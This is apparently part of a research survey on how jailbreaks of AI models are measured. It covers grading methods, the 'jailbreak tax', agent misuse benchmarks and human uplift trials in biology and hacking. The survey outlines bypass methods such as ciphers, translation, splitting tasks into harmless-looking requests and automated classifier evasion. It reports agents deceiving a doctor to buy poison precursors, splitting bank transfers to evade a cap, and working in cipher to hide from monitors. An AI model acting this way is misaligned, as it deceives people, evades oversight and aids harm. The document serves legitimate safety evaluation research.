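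Both results can be correct. FAR.AI used fixed prompts in ordinary chat, while the institute's experts could presumably adjust their approach as they went. OpenAI may also have changed its safeguards between the two tests. But a company advertising GPT-5.5 and a critic of the model could each quote the result that suited them.

Any cut-off will separate some techniques that are almost equally useful to an attacker. By FAR.AI's definition, a technique that unlocks 54 of 72 requests about biological weapons is universal, but one that unlocks 53 is not. The definition also requires success in only one domain. FAR.AI's announcement says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested", but the technical report does not support that claim. It gives $58 as the cost of a bypass that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the expert's candidates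 was universal for biology on that model.

Long tasks make it harder to tell what a safeguard let through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a benchmark in which a model must turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but on average only after 27 turns. That result would impress a tester who counts finished attacks, but counting every helpful answer would also require knowing what the model had written before the flag.

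The clearest dispute about definitions comes from the testing of Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to make it reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. The testers found no universal bypass but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its rules allowed everything Fable had done. In one case, Fable had found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had divided the work into requests that were each acceptable, without giving Fable the overall aim.

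Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got one only by using a second, weaker model for the critical steps. Depending on the definition, the testers broke the safeguard 11 times, four times or not at all. Anthropic's count of zero is a fair reading of its own rules, which govern single requests and not whole projects. Anthropic also argues that Fable added little capability, since it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help, but this is a prediction and not a test result.

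Developers usually settle such disputes themselves. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, says that companies listen to reports of bypasses but contest how serious they are and decide for themselves when to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which publishes its own leaderboard and tests unreleased models for many developers, so he knows the process well but is not a neutral observer.

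### What a strong barrier is worth

These measures give a reasonable picture of how strong a safeguard is when the attacker, the requests and the grader are all specified. They are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for checking whether a fix has worked. FAR.AI's results are strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had much weaker safeguards in July than their two rivals, even if the exact prices are unreliable.

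They are much weaker evidence of whether the safeguard blocks the right requests. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so reports of the rate also need to count the harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. FAR.AI's ranking doesn't include this count, and Fable 5, which did well on it, was blocking a great deal of ordinary programming work at the time.

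The measures also don't establish how much a bypass helps an attacker. Timm and colleagues "do not directly assess accuracy or ultimate uplift". Red-teamers rather than weapons specialists checked their graders, and they judged whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, not whether it was correct. A detailed recipe with the wrong temperature would therefore count as a success.

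The cost of a bypass also means little unless we know what the attacker gets from it. Spending $14,000 would make no sense for an answer available in a library, but it would be a low price for a criminal gang that wanted an unknown flaw in hospital software.

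## Experiments on whether bypassed answers are useful

A model that has stopped refusing may still give a bad answer. It may ramble, misread the question or get the chemistry wrong, and then the attacker gains nothing from the bypass. Since 2024 researchers have tried to measure whether a model will answer separately from how good its answers are. Early experiments found that many bypasses made the answers much worse. This effect seems to be much smaller in stronger models, so a bypass is now a better sign of danger than it was two years ago.

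### Answers that only looked harmful

One paper reported that questions translated into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got mostly empty or incoherent answers, which was one reason to doubt that bypassed answers are useful. The original paper had printed the start of what looked like bomb instructions, but the full answers Souly and colleagues obtained contained nothing useful for making a bomb.

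They built a test called StrongREJECT, with 313 questions that leading models normally refuse. A separate grading model decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer that is completely vague and unconvincing. An answer with 1 for *specific* and 0.5 for *convincing* scores 0.75.

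Souly and colleagues then had five people rate 1,361 answers and compared their ratings with those of several automated graders. The crudest grader counted any answer as a success if it lacked a stock refusal phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, it overstated success by 0.48 on average and tended to rank the bypass methods in the wrong order. A grader based on GPT-4 overstated success by 0.21, and StrongREJECT by 0.01.

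The answers might have been poor because the models withheld information even when they didn't refuse, or because the bypasses made them less competent. The team applied 37 bypass methods to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its refusals. Dolphin answered without a bypass, so any drop in quality had to come from the bypass. The team also applied the methods to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

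An attacker can try several methods and keep the best answer. When Souly and colleagues did this for each question, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three of the ordinary models they tested. Most of the individual bypasses were much weaker than their inventors had claimed, but the models' safeguards were still easy to get around.

A poor grader can still badly misjudge whether a jailbreak worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong as a jailbreak on three small open models. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of attempts as successful, while a model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 2.7%. They had no human ratings to check the graders against, and they note that disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong. But in 31 of the 50 answers they read,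 the model had only translated the request back into English.

A stricter grader doesn't always give a reassuring result. The same researchers sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, 100 times without any bypass technique. Half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, as judged by the StrongREJECT instructions.

Graders have improved since 2024. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human ratings of two sets of answers. JADES, which splits each question into parts and scores them separately, agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT's method came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

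Many grading errors still exaggerate the danger. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that widely used graders based on GPT-4 overstated success by an average of 27%. Jin and colleagues' automated judge rated the harmfulness of answers about chemistry and biology 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than three experts did. FAR.AI's graders instead missed real bypasses.

StrongREJECT also has two limitations that a better grader would not fix. An answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. And Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, which made grading easier and publication safer, so even a perfect score shows little capability gain.

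### Harmless questions with known answers

It is hard to check whether bomb instructions are correct, and irresponsible to test them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then bypassed the refusals and graded the models' answers.

They induced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was a standing instruction not to answer questions about a subject such as biology. Another was to train a model further on examples of refusing such questions. The third was to rewrite school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the sums, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse. The strange wording might have confused the model, so they also rewrote the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that the model could solve in that form.

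The team tried eight attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, using five benchmarks of biology and maths questions. Some attacks had another AI model rewrite the question, and others translated it, added text found by an automated search, or showed the model many examples of similar questions being answered. Two simpler attacks reversed the refusals directly, one with a contrary instruction and the other with further training.

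The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when someone bypasses its refusals:

tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Here *B* is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse anything, and *J* is its accuracy after a bypass, counting only the questions it answers. If refusals counted as wrong answers, an attack that rarely worked would seem to make the model less capable.

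The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The mid-sized Llama normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. One attack, in which another model rewrote the question, removed 91% of that accuracy, which would leave it solving about 8%. A contrary instruction caused no loss, and further training and long lists of examples caused little. The loss therefore depended on the attack and was not an unavoidable result of overcoming a refusal.

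Attacks that got past refusals equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so an attack's success rate doesn't show how good the answers are. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got an answer to more than 99% of the reworded maths problems, but the model lost up to 26% of its accuracy when jailbroken. The mistakes could be hard to spot. In one problem about drug shipments, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but misapplied a series of pay rises and answered 7 kilograms when the right answer was 20.

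Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether more capable models have a lower jailbreak tax, meaning they lose less accuracy when their safeguards are bypassed. The largest Llama model had 405 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the smallest, but its tax was about as high for most attacks. In 2025 it was therefore reasonable to hope that bypasses would keep making answers less accurate as models improved.

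### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against that hope. The study, done at Anthropic, tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models. Most of the bypasses came from outside experts who had been attacking Anthropic's real safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the text with a cipher. The models answered questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each bypass, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best result, as a competent attacker would.

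Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Their accuracy on each benchmark was as follows.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, bypassed | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
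| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Multi-step cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of Opus's average loss came from the cloning problems. Without them, the loss would be about 3.5%. Even on those problems, the bypassed Opus did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a bypass. An attacker cares about the absolute quality of the answer, so a modest performance loss in a very capable model offers little protection.

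These results seem to contradict the finding about the largest Llama, which may be because the attacks were different. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers that preserved the question, and the stronger models were better at decoding the ciphers. When another AI model rewrites the question, part of the original may be lost, and even a very capable model can't answer the missing part. The Llama models were also all from one generation and differed mainly in size. The tax therefore seems likely to shrink as models get stronger if the attack leaves the question intact, but not necessarily for other attacks.

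The most worrying result comes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the AI Security Institute's automated attack. On three Claude models protected by classifiers, it got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifier. Opus 4.6, with maximum thinking, lost only 2% of its accuracy under the attack. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce answer quality any further, so an attacker didn't have to accept worse answers in exchange for better evasion.

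Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case should not assume that bypasses make a model much less capable. This conclusion is more credible because their employer would benefit if bypasses did reduce capability that much. But the study covers only one company's models and tests them on harmless multiple-choice questions in place of dangerous tasks. It also measures the loss of capability separately from the chance that a bypass succeeds, and most of the 28 bypasses no longer defeat Anthropic's classifiers.

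A simple formula shows why the size of the tax matters so much. If *S* is the share of requests that get an answer and *T* is the tax, the share that get a correct answer is

*S* × *B* × (1 − *T*).

Suppose 80% of requests get through to a model that normally answers 90% of questions correctly. The attacker gets a correct answer to about 7% of requests if the tax is 90%, and to about 68% if the tax is 5%. As the tax approaches zero, anyone who can reliably bypass the safeguard can use nearly all of the model's capability.

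The conduct-based and outcome-based standards would then lead to the same judgment more often, since bypasses would rarely produce bad answers. They would still differ, as they did over Fable 5, when other tools could give the same answer, because the bypass would then help an attacker little even if it didn't make the answer worse.

Zhu and colleagues also provide some of the best experimental support for treating a bypass as a warning even when the answer it produces is useless. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A developer who dismissed those bypasses because Haiku's answers were nonsense would have been wrong about Opus.

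### Agents that can finish the job

Answering exam questions is still very different from carrying out an attack. An agent is a model that can operate software by itself, so testers can watch whether it completes a harmful task instead of guessing how useful its advice would be.

Bypasses may reduce performance more on open-ended tasks that require a model to use tools and direct other agents. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on 30 such tasks in biology, and nine bypasses reduced its score by an average of 40%. Part of the drop came from hiding the work from monitors. By default, the agent decoded a disguised instruction once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could read, so the researchers told it to work in cipher throughout. It managed this only some of the time. Bypasses that used no cipher also lowered the score, however, and Zhu and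 colleagues call the results preliminary because a skilled attacker might adapt the bypasses better.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, scores both whether an agent refuses and how much of the task it completes. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that scoring completion separates successful bypasses from those that stop a model refusing but leave it unable to do the task. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks without any bypass. With a standard bypass, its refusals fell from 49% to 14% and completion rose to 73%.

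Those tasks used artificial tools. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real phones with commercial apps. The researchers took the misuse cases from official accounts of people breaking laws and regulations, and gave five agents the same 50 tasks in plain language. A person had to approve every step and normally blocked the last one if it would hurt somebody, such as sending a message to a fraud victim, but the researchers still counted the task as completed.

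| Model operating the phone | Refused | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 0% | 78% | 22% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 96% | 4% |

The last column shows why the two measures need to be separate. GUI-Owl never refused, but it failed more than a fifth of the tasks. Counting only refusals would make it look more dangerous than Gemini, which refused 14% of the tasks but completed all the others.

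In a larger test that looked only at the first step, GPT-5.4 refused 38% of tasks, half its rate on the phones. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, but an agent can evidently start a task and then stop when the task's purpose becomes clear. Checking only the first response would miss those later refusals. GUI-Owl recognised 68.8% of harmful instructions when asked whether they were harmful, but it never refused to carry one out.

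The 68.8% average completion rate across the five agents is not a rate of serious crime, because the regulations cover fraud and the purchase of dangerous materials but also posts that discourage marriage or flaunt wealth, which would be legal in many countries. A person could also do the tasks by hand, in an average of 78 seconds. GUI-Owl took 58 seconds, while the commercial models took more than three minutes. So for most of these tasks, the agent helped by saving labour. That could matter a lot to someone posting thousands of fake reviews, but little to someone sending one message.

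In one of the more alarming runs, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to write a prescription and bought a drug from which someone could make a highly toxic substance. The researchers had not used any bypass technique. The request was openly dangerous, so the run was a failure under both conduct-based and outcome-based standards.

The fraud tasks are harder to classify. Agents completed them more often than almost any other kind, and Gemini refused only 1.4% of them at the first step, compared with 7.2% of the harassment tasks. Many consisted of sending a message or posting contact details, which people also do routinely for honest reasons. People can sometimes get harmful help without bypassing any safeguard, and under a conduct-based standard this doesn't count as a failure.

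### Attempts and effects

Counting completed tasks also has a weakness, since it misses harmful attempts that fail only because another system stops them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) measured attempts and effects separately in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, control of a simulated bank account. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round the cap. The requests were ordinary business instructions, with no attempt to trick the models.

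Llama never recommended breaking the rules when it could only talk, but when it could make transfers, it broke them or tried to in up to 85% of runs, depending on the kind of request. In one example, a model refused in conversation to transfer $2,000 but sent $1,000 twice when it had access to the account.

The researchers ran the transfer tests in two settings. One blocked forbidden transfers and recorded the attempts, and the other allowed them. For requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs when transfers were blocked and completed one in 41% of runs when they were allowed.

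Yu and colleagues argue that counting only effects hides risk. If the bank's controls stop every forbidden transfer, an evaluator who looks at the accounts will conclude that the agent is safe, even if it tries to break the rules most of the time. But the controls may fail, or the agent may find a route they don't cover.

The argument is sound, but the two percentages support it less well than they appear to. Yu and colleagues write that the controls suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions, but the 41% comes from the setting where the controls let violations through, so blocking cannot explain why it is lower. Llama may have behaved differently in the two settings, or some of its transfers may have failed for other reasons. The study also covers only one task and two old models, and it tests whether the models obey rules, not whether they resist misuse.

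Counting attempts is most useful for judging the separate layers of a misuse safeguard, because it shows a developer how much the safeguard depends on the output classifier.

### Training a model on the safety of its answers

A developer can also build the difference between refusing and answering safely into training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 had learned to refuse requests that seemed malicious. The researchers gave o3 two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when the request sounded like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was blunter, although the answer would have been equally dangerous either way.

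The new method, called safe-completion training, rewards the model according to what it writes:

reward = *helpfulness* × *safety*

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A seriously dangerous answer has a safety score of 0 and gets no credit, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it gets little. The model usually does best by giving whatever part of the answer is safe, or by explaining why it can't help and suggesting an alternative.

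Under OpenAI's revised policy on illegal activity, whether an answer is safe depends on whether it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". This is close to a test of capability gain, though it doesn't specify what other tools the user might have. The policy also keeps a conduct-based rule. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should decline to give him even general information that it would give to anyone else.

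OpenAI compared GPT-5's thinking version with o3 on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. On a separate set of prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This outcome-based measure is useful because two models with the same number of failures could pose very different risks.

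GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways, so OpenAI compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The benefits were smaller in this comparison. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, but made little difference to safety on malicious requests. On the biology prompts, the safe-completion version was about as safe as the refusal-trained version and more helpful. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe and 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

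These tests mostly used requests from ordinary users, so they don't show how well the training resists a skilled attacker. Someone might also collect several safe partial answers and work out the rest. The method also makes refusal rates harder to interpret. A model trained this way may respond to a dangerous question with general safety advice but without a refusal phrase, which the crudest graders would count as a successful bypass.

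## Trials of what people can do with a model's help

A correct answer is no use to an attacker who can't understand it or act on it. The most direct way to find out whether people can is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give everyone the same task, which stands in for a harmful one. One group can use an AI model, while the other has only ordinary tools such as search engines. Because the groups were assigned at random, a clear difference between their scores is probably due to the model and is an estimate of the capability gain.

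In these trials, people with a model have done much better at written biology problems, but in the largest published laboratory trial, models made no clear difference to how many people completed the lab work. Most trials remove the model's safeguards, so they measure roughly how much a complete bypass would help an attacker, but not how hard it would be to achieve.

### Absolute and relative gain

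If 5% of people complete a task with ordinary tools and 10% complete it with a model, the absolute gain is 5 percentage points and the relative gain is twofold. A rise from 40% to 80% is also twofold, but it adds 40 successes per hundred people instead of 5. Anyone estimating how many more attackers would succeed needs the absolute gain, while the relative gain makes it easier to compare tasks scored in different ways.

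Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure:

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

If somebody can do the task with the model and nobody can do it without, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a flag for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, the flag could depend on one person's luck. If one person succeeds with the model, a single success without it lowers *U* from infinity to 1.

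Developers usually call the gain "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats "uplift study" as a colloquial label and avoids it because the label doesn't specify how a study worked or what it estimated.

The first well-known studies, from 2024, found little benefit from using a model. In a RAND study that Vaccaro and colleagues summarise, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the teams with a model scored 0.94 times as well as those without. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, who had either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 1.15 times as well as those without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

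### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could outscore 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, explains that nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this.

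The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and doctors use it in gene therapy. The researchers gave participants goals and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions.

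One group of 76 people had the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) completed all three.

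Other measures favoured the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced success, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

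Over the eight weeks, participants who had models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models grew more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

### Novices at a desk

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on biology work that needs only a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from six biology benchmarks over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer tasks that involved programming, usually one each, with up to 13 hours for the hardest.

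Models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had at most half an hour per question, so the novices' lead over them may partly reflect extra time. On many benchmarks, the models alone outscored the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%.

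Some other written tests have given similar results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also said that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". That doesn't by itself show that the model made them more capable, because five of Hong and colleagues' novices succeeded at such tasks without one.

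### Why the desk and the laboratory disagree

Part of the explanation is that lab work takes physical skill. It is hard to learn from text what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile, which may be why people valued the videos so much. Another part is that experts write the benchmark questions, and they know the right terms and include the relevant facts. A novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

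Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed this in the DNA task, where the models recommended the wrong fragments and materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the wrong ones.

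Poor manual skill was not the only obstacle in the trial, so better advice could have helped participants. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same work, and a repeat of the trial with these models might well show a larger gain.

Scoring also matters because a written test gives credit for each correct answer, while an attempt to grow a virus either works or fails. A single mistake can ruin weeks of correct lab work.

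### Biologists with Mythos

Developers now report trials in their system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, none of them weapons specialists, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Experts checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
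|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six biologists who had only the internet scored significantly lower than those with Mythos Preview. But nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol, and a protocol with four fatal mistakes fails, as does one with eight. The model's help therefore raised scores without leading to a protocol that works. It could still be useful to an attacker with the skill to find and correct the last few errors.

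The table also shows how unreliable results from small groups are. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than biologists with the older Opus 4.5, but probably not because the newer model was worse at biology. The Opus 4.5 group had spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, a few weak participants can shift the average.

In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by having five teams of three non-experts plan a biological catastrophe with its help. The teams reported moderate to high gains at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise, pairs made up of a biologist and someone skilled at using AI models used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The pairs took 16 hours to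 do work that expert graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Because every pair had the model, the exercise compared generalists with specialists and did not measure what the model added. The baseline of 40 to 95 days is the graders' estimate, and nobody tested it. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1, reported in September, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With five or six teams, either result could be due to chance.

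### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a gain that really exists. If *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *a* sets how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and *b* sets how often they will accept missing a real gain. With the usual choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, *a* is 1.96 and *b* is 0.84. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the sum is

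*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432.

The trial would need 864 people in all, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If each attended 39 four-hour sessions, together they would spend about 135,000 hours in the laboratory. Larger gains are much easier to detect.

| Rise in success rate | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 432 | 715 |
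| 5% to 15% | 138 | 228 |
| 5% to 25% | 47 | 77 |

With 77 people in each group, a trial has only about a 22% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. A null result is weak evidence of safety, because researchers would usually get one even if the model had doubled the success rate.

Success rates were lower than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, and a survey of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise to about 12%.

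The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence against a very large gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that studies should have 95% power to detect a fivefold gain. From a 5% baseline, that takes about 77 people per group, which is almost exactly how many the trial had. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, accordingly reports no significant advantage on the hardest measure but a positive trend.

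A fivefold gain is a questionable target for these trials. If many people were trying to make a weapon, a model that doubled their success rate would be a serious problem, and a trial designed to detect a fivefold gain would probably miss it. Danger also may not rise in proportion to laboratory success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future study found a fivefold gain.

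Researchers who want to claim that a model is safe need an equivalence test, in which they state in advance the largest gain they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The 95% range for Hong and colleagues' main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. The model would have passed if the limit had been a fivefold gain, but not if it had been a doubling.

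### Mythos and the price of finding flaws

Much of the evidence on hacking comes from models working alone, because hacking tests are easier to automate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview and distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting a known one, since an attacker needs to do both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equal, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

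The practical gain in finding flaws is much less certain. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

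The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. But curl is an unusually hard test and may have had few flaws left for any tool to find. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

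A randomised trial could separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending. Researchers would give every team the same budget and the same unfamiliar code, then randomly assign each team to use Mythos or an older model. No one has done this yet. For now, the review suggests that a bypass is more useful to an attacker if it gets a Mythos-class model to write exploits than if it only gets the model to point out flaws. That broadly supports Anthropic's decision, after the Fable 5 dispute, to treat exploit development as the more serious use.

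### Baseline, skill and time

A trial's result depends heavily on which tools the comparison group can use. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool for theirs, so they estimated the gain from AI as a whole. That estimate is useful to a government worried about AI and biology, but a developer deciding whether to release another model needs to know what that model adds to those already available. Anthropic's virology trial comes closer to measuring this because it included people using an older model, but an attacker's real alternative may be another company's model or a free one.

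Ordinary sources can also change how well people do without a model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, everyone received the scientific paper that described the key method. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them 53%, so the gain disappeared. The models may help mostly by finding the right document, in which case an attacker who already has it would gain much less.

The users' skill matters just as much, and it isn't obvious whom to test. There are many novices, but most are so far from being able to make a weapon that even a large relative gain may leave them unable to. A trained biologist needs less help and can recognise bad advice. Anthropic's testers found that people who already knew more gained more from Mythos 5. A trial that finds no gain for novices is therefore weak evidence about experts, who may become dangerous first. In hacking, by contrast, evidence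 was missing for non-experts, so the British government's testers commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial with 157 people below expert level.

Participants' skill at using AI also varied. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing models, so their gains may be larger than an ordinary beginner's.

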